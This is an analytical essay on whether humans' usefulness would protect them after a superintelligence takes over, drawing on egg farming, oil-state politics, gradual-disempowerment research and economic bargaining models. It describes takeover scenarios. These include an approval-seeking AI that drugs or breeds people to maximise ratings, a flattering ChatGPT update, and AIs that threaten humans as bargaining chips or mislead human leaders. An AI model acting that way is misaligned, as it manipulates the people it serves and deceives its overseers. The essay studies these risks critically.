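A superintelligence that sent probes across the galaxy might eventually meet aliens, or AIs built by them. Some people have argued that it would therefore study its own origins closely, since the history of one civilisation might help it predict others. A reader of *AI Needs Us?* makes a version of this argument, in which the AI simulates humans to work out what other AIs, and the species that built them, might be like.

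Humanity is a single example, though, no matter how many humans there are. To learn which parts of human history were accidents, an AI would have to rerun that history many times with small changes, which only a simulation allows. It might need a sample of living people to get the simulation right, but after that it wouldn't need any. The same reader expects the AI to switch off the simulations too once it has its data, and warns that they could involve suffering on a large scale.

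An AI might also sell records of humans to aliens. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the most plausible story they know in which humanity goes on living after a superintelligence takes over. The AI keeps records of the people it killed. Its probes meet a distant civilisation with its own superintelligence, and the aliens buy a copy of the records and run digital humans for their own purposes. The humans in this alien zoo could debate whether everyone technically died, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't consider this a happy ending.

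One copy of the record would be enough for any number of buyers, and it would be far easier to deliver than a person. Accelerating a 66 kg body to a tenth of the speed of light takes about 3 × 10¹⁶ joules, close to what a large nuclear reactor generates in a year, not counting the food, air and ship. The 5 milligrams of DNA that could store the same person's brain wiring would need about 14 million times less energy.

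The AI would also have to wait a long time for a buyer. Hanson and colleagues estimated in 2021 that a civilisation expanding from Earth would meet another in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, so the descendants of people kept alive for the sale would no longer be human by then, and an AI that wanted to sell aliens a twenty-first-century human would have to store one.

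Living people would be worth more to a buyer that cared about them. Suppose two AIs from different companies share control of the Earth, and one is indifferent to people while the other slightly prefers that they survive. The second could offer the first something in return for leaving people alone, or the two could agree on a joint plan that gave some weight to each one's goals, which forum writers call a "value handshake". Such a deal could protect everyone alive, in whatever condition the second AI insisted on. Scans would be enough only if the second AI accepted them as a substitute. An alien buyer with a similar preference could ask for the same protection, but its offer would probably arrive hundreds of millions of years too late.

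The indifferent AI would then have a use for people as something to trade, but only because the other AI valued them for their own sake. It would also have a reason to threaten them whenever it wanted more in return.

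## Whether being useful would protect people

People who were useful to an AI could still have terrible lives. Their usefulness would give the AI a reason to keep them producing whatever it wanted, but a reason to treat them well only where that affected what they produced. Farm animals have been in this position for thousands of years.

### What an egg farmer wants

Laying hens pass all three tests that most proposed uses for humans fail. They supply eggs, the eggs are worth more than the feed, and nothing else makes eggs as cheaply. Their usefulness has greatly increased their numbers, to about eight billion, or roughly one for every person.

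Being useful has done much less for the hens. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky point out that factory farms mainly care about the number of eggs, and that this decides almost everything else. Farmers have bred hens to lay about 300 eggs a year, while the chicken's wild ancestor lays perhaps a dozen. Laying that many takes so much calcium from a hen's bones that they break easily. Hatcheries kill billions of male chicks a year because they can't lay and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat. American industry guidelines allow a caged hen as little as 430 square centimetres, about seven-tenths of a sheet of A4 paper. When she lays less, usually before she is two, the farmer sends her to slaughter, although she could live for several more years.

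A farmer has some reason to look after hens, since a sick or starving hen lays fewer eggs, but only until the next improvement in care costs more than the extra eggs are worth. Beyond that point, improvements have come from people who care about the birds. The European Union banned bare cages from 2012 because enough voters disliked them. Even farmers who are fond of their cattle decide which of them may mate, because the farm's income depends on it.

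Hens are also useful only until something replaces them. Companies already make egg-white protein with yeast. If yeast could make whole eggs more cheaply than hens, farmers would stop breeding hens, and most of the eight billion would have no successors.

### An AI that wants approval

Suppose that training an AI on people's ratings of its answers produced a superintelligence that wanted approval for its own sake, but only from living humans. Machines could not then replace people as the source of that approval.

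Their welfare would still matter to the AI only when it changed how much they approved. Someone living an ordinary life might approve of the AI's actions 20 times a day. Someone kept in a small room, on a drug that made everything seem wonderful, could press an approval button every ten seconds for 16 hours a day, or 5,760 times. The AI would get 288 times as much of what it wanted from the second person, probably with less upkeep. It would also have a reason to breed people who were easy to please.

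An AI meant to value human happiness might not need people at all if it had learned to value something slightly different. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that machines should learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and that their basic motive should be to produce it. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence built this way might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces, in the same 2008 chapter as his line about atoms.

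A mild version of the problem has already occurred. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, partly using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, and the new version flattered people and praised their bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew it within days. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) suggests that more capable AI could find people's psychological weaknesses much faster than today's recommendation algorithms, which already learn what content holds people's attention. In the worst case, people would spend their energy on goals useful to AI systems, drawn in by content far more compelling than today's social media.

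A better goal would count only approval that people gave freely, after learning the facts and thinking them over. The AI would then have to leave people able to learn and to say no. But such a goal would already largely describe how to treat people well. The AI's makers might have hoped that having it seek approval would let them avoid the problem of giving it concern for human welfare, but they would have had to solve that problem to specify the goal.

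Mistreated people can withhold their approval, whereas hens can't choose to withhold their eggs. An AI that needed people's approval and had no easy way to change what they approved of would have to please them, much as a shop has to please customers who can go elsewhere.

### Workers, taxpayers and soldiers

Work can also give people power because they can withhold it. On 24 October 1975, about 90 percent of the women in Iceland stopped work for the day, including housework and childcare. Many schools and factories closed, and parliament passed an equal-pay law the following year.

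Kulveit and colleagues argue that people get much of what they want from institutions because of this kind of power, even when nobody uses it. A woman can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to be paid, and she has the money because somebody else wants her work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy, so companies that want to grow have to make things people will buy.

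Governments need people as well. They gain from educating workers whose income they can tax, and those that draw soldiers from the whole population can't treat it too badly. Even a dictator needs guards, who may refuse an order. In August 1991, members of the Soviet security service's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev soon collapsed.

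Kulveit and colleagues think AI could remove this dependence gradually, without any AI planning to take power. Companies that replace workers with cheaper AI win customers from those that don't. Wages become a smaller share of income, so people's spending has less influence on what the economy produces. Governments collect more of their taxes from AI profits, and competition with other countries pushes them to automate their armies and offices. Protesters then have less leverage over governments, and AI surveillance makes protests easier to stop. Companies also use their growing wealth to press for laws that let them automate more.

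Kulveit and colleagues propose, among other remedies, taxing the machines to give everyone an income. But they warn that this could shift the problem from the economy to the state, because people would depend on the government for their income just as it stopped depending on them for taxes.

They consider two outcomes. In the milder one, people are richer than today but have little say in what happens. In the worse one, people eventually can't meet their basic needs because AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

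### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI to oil. A government that sells oil can become rich without a productive population, and they think AI would put governments and companies everywhere in that position. Their argument has five steps:

1. Powerful organisations look after people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because people can vote leaders out or revolt.
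2. AI takes over the work of junior office staff, so companies stop hiring them. It then replaces employees at higher levels, and robots gradually take over physical work.
3. Governments come to rely on taxes from companies that sell or use AI.
4. Spending on schools and welfare no longer pays for itself through a more productive workforce, and a country that continues it may fall behind its rivals.
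5. People without wages can't buy much, so companies trade mainly with governments and one another.

A common objection is that some jobs will survive because people want a human to do them. Most parents, for example, would want a human teacher. Drago and Laine reply that the demand for teachers doesn't matter if nobody with money has a reason to fund schools.

Their argument doesn't require wages to collapse. In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income can fall towards zero while wages hold steady. If that share were 1 percent, a strike by every worker on Earth would reduce output by only about 1 percent.

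Military technology has changed people's bargaining power before. Drago and Laine give the example of bronze, which made excellent weapons but was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate a battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men, and power and wealth became less concentrated. Cheap autonomous drones could have the opposite effect, because a government with them would need few soldiers and have less to fear from an uprising.

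People still control most of the powerful actors in this argument. But if human rulers neglected citizens they no longer needed, it would be hard to expect better from an AI that had never cared about them.

### Evidence from oil states

The evidence from resource-rich countries is mixed. Drago and Laine mention the Democratic Republic of Congo, where 73.5 percent of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024 despite an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals. The example is weak because untapped minerals provide no revenue and the country has also suffered decades of war.

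*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2024) offers a better comparison, between Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource revenue of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109 over the same period, and most people remained very poor.

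Oil revenue can't explain this difference. Eibl and Hertog argue that the rulers of oil states pay for generous welfare when they fear subversion that could bring down the regime. Oman's rulers faced a serious rebellion in Dhofar province in the 1960s and 1970s, and services expanded rapidly afterwards. Omanis' ability to cause trouble may therefore have protected them more than their ability to pay taxes. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would work against a government with advanced AI, which could detect a revolt early and suppress it with drones. They also note that a government could withdraw its concessions once the danger had passed.

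Norway is the best-known counterexample. It has invested its oil wealth in a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and its people are among the richest in the world. Drago and Laine attribute this to the stable democracy, working courts and low corruption Norway had before it found oil. They cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not.

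But Norway has always needed its people. By Drago and Laine's figures, oil provides about 30 percent of its government's revenue, and the rest includes taxes on people's work. Saudi Arabia's government gets about 75 percent of its revenue from oil, but it still needs doctors, engineers and soldiers. No oil state has shown what would happen if machines could do every job.

Political scientists also disagree about how strong the pattern is. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, finds good evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer, increases some kinds of corruption and helps trigger conflict in poorer countries. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that particular events in the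 history of the Middle East and North Africa make it look as if there is a worldwide effect.

The claim that resources harm the economy is no more certain. In *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse*, Frankel (2026) says the experience of Australia, Chile, Norway and the United States does not support the idea that oil and gas production must crowd out manufacturing. Oil states are therefore better evidence that rulers can neglect people they don't need than that rulers generally will.

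### Who would lose power

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a detailed critique posted on a forum, accepts that governments might stop serving most citizens but doubts that everyone would lose power. If wages disappeared, income would go to the owners of capital, who are people. If AIs earned wages too, competition between copies might push their pay down to their running costs, or governments could tax it at more than half and give the money to people. The few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies would also have honest AI advisers to warn them if they were losing control.

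The critique therefore predicts that power will become concentrated in the hands of a few people. It describes cases in which every human loses power even though AI does what its makers intend, but its rough guess is that these are a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also argues that a gradual decline would give people time to respond.

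This is a good objection to the claim that all humans would lose power, but it offers little comfort to someone who lives on a salary and owns no shares. It also depends on AI advisers being honest. A misaligned AI could mislead the few dozen people in charge while they still formally owned everything.

The economist Tyler Cowen makes a different criticism in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025). One person has almost no bargaining power against the rest of society acting together, with or without AI, yet society rarely preys on people who aren't criminals. Cowen thinks this is because others don't collude enough to do it. He sees no convincing argument that AIs would collude against humans either, especially across rival countries such as China and the United States, and he expects cheap copies of AI systems to keep ownership spread out.

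But egg farmers don't need to collude against hens. They compete with one another, and a farmer who pays for more space risks losing customers to one who doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues rely on the same kind of competition, so much of their argument would hold even if AIs didn't collude. Cowen's lone individual is a stronger example. She is safe partly because the laws that protect her also protect everyone else, and Hanson hopes the same would be true of people living among AIs.

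In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) raises the sociological objection that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards disaster, with each change making the next one worse, without serious opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening and organise against it. He also argues that expectations about AI could cause upheaval before the AI exists, which he calls a social singularity, just as customers who believe a bank is about to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money.

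Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to defeat those who resist. The outcome may depend on when people resist, since strikes and boycotts would be most effective while machines still depended on human workers and companies on human customers.

### At the mercy of a kind AI

People might not need bargaining power if the AI in charge were kind. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said in 1970 that people might never regain control once computers had it, and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

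Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that having an AI as master would be a disaster even if it treated people well. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, in which one party dominates another when it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is able to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the interfering party to consider the interests and opinions of those affected. Having this power is enough for domination, even if it is never used. A dog, for example, may be free to roam the house, but only for as long as its owner allows it.

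A democratic government interferes in people's lives too, for instance by taxing them. Citizens can still be free because they can challenge its decisions and ultimately overthrow it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, so Sparrow thinks it would dominate people even if it were guaranteed never to want to harm them, since it would still have the power to. People who knew this would have a strong reason to pander to it, just as dogs and cats work to please the people who feed them.

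*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* contains a reply to this argument, though it does not mention Sparrow. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an AI that shared their aims could handle difficult problems better. People might gain more effective control over how their lives went by handing decisions to such an AI, in which case refusing could be a grave mistake.

The reply is persuasive if people value control mainly for its results. Patients let surgeons make decisions for them while they are unconscious, and are usually better off for it. But patients can choose their surgeon and sue afterwards, whereas nobody could choose or sue a superintelligence. Sparrow accepts that people might sometimes have good reason to become an AI's pets, but argues that they would be giving up their freedom, whatever they got in return.

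### When usefulness protects

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, offers a more hopeful account of how people might fare under an AI that gives their welfare no weight. He imagines an AI that wants zinc to make paperclips and can either buy it from people or steal it. If people can punish theft severely enough, the AI will buy the zinc.

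He then considers cases where people are progressively weaker. If they can't punish the AI but can move to a rival's territory, it has to limit what it takes, or they will leave and it will lose their future output. If they can't leave either, a patient AI still lets them keep something, because they will produce less if it takes everything.

Suppose people would produce 100 tonnes of zinc a year if the AI took nothing, and one tonne less for every percentage point it took. The AI would get the most by taking half, or 25 tonnes a year. If it could instead seize 100 tonnes once and get nothing afterwards, it would do better to take half each year, provided it cared equally about each of the next five years.

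In the hardest case, the AI has no long-term interest in people. People can still threaten to produce only what they need to survive, and the AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined, so it may do better to pay in advance. Thompson bases this argument on Peter Leeson's study of banditry in precolonial west central Africa. People are worse off at each stage, but the worst outcome requires an AI that doesn't care about the future and that people can't punish or escape.

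Like Salib and Goldstein's model, all these arguments assume that people are better partners than their replacements. If robots could mine the zinc more cheaply, people's threat to stop mining would be useless. Thompson's patient AI also resembles an egg farmer who leaves hens enough to keep laying, so people could avoid catastrophe in this sense and still have very poor lives.

For usefulness to protect people, they must therefore first be able to refuse. They must be able to stop supplying what the AI wants, survive while they do so, and prevent it from forcing them. The plague that reached England in 1348 killed perhaps half the population and left labour scarce. Parliament tried to hold wages down, but workers could leave for employers who paid more, and wages rose. In parts of eastern Europe, lords responded instead by tying peasants to the land, and serfdom became harsher over the following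 centuries. The peasants' work was valuable in both places, but in eastern Europe its value gave the lords a reason to stop them leaving.

Refusal works only while the AI has no substitute for people. People still have that advantage, and before it disappears they could use it to win protections that outlast it. Norway, similarly, had democratic institutions in place before it found oil.

The protections most likely to last are rights that don't depend on what someone produces. In Qatar, foreigners make up about nine in ten residents and do most of the work, but they were much less safe than citizens. Until 2020, most migrant workers could not change jobs without their employer's permission. Qatari citizens receive generous benefits because they are citizens, whether or not the economy needs their work.

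Such rights last only if someone can enforce them or whoever has power wants to respect them. People could enforce their own rights while an AI still needed them, and other AIs might enforce those rights later if the AIs needed the same laws. A superintelligence that had no rivals and didn't need people would respect their rights only if it cared about people or about the rights themselves, and their usefulness would not protect them in either case.
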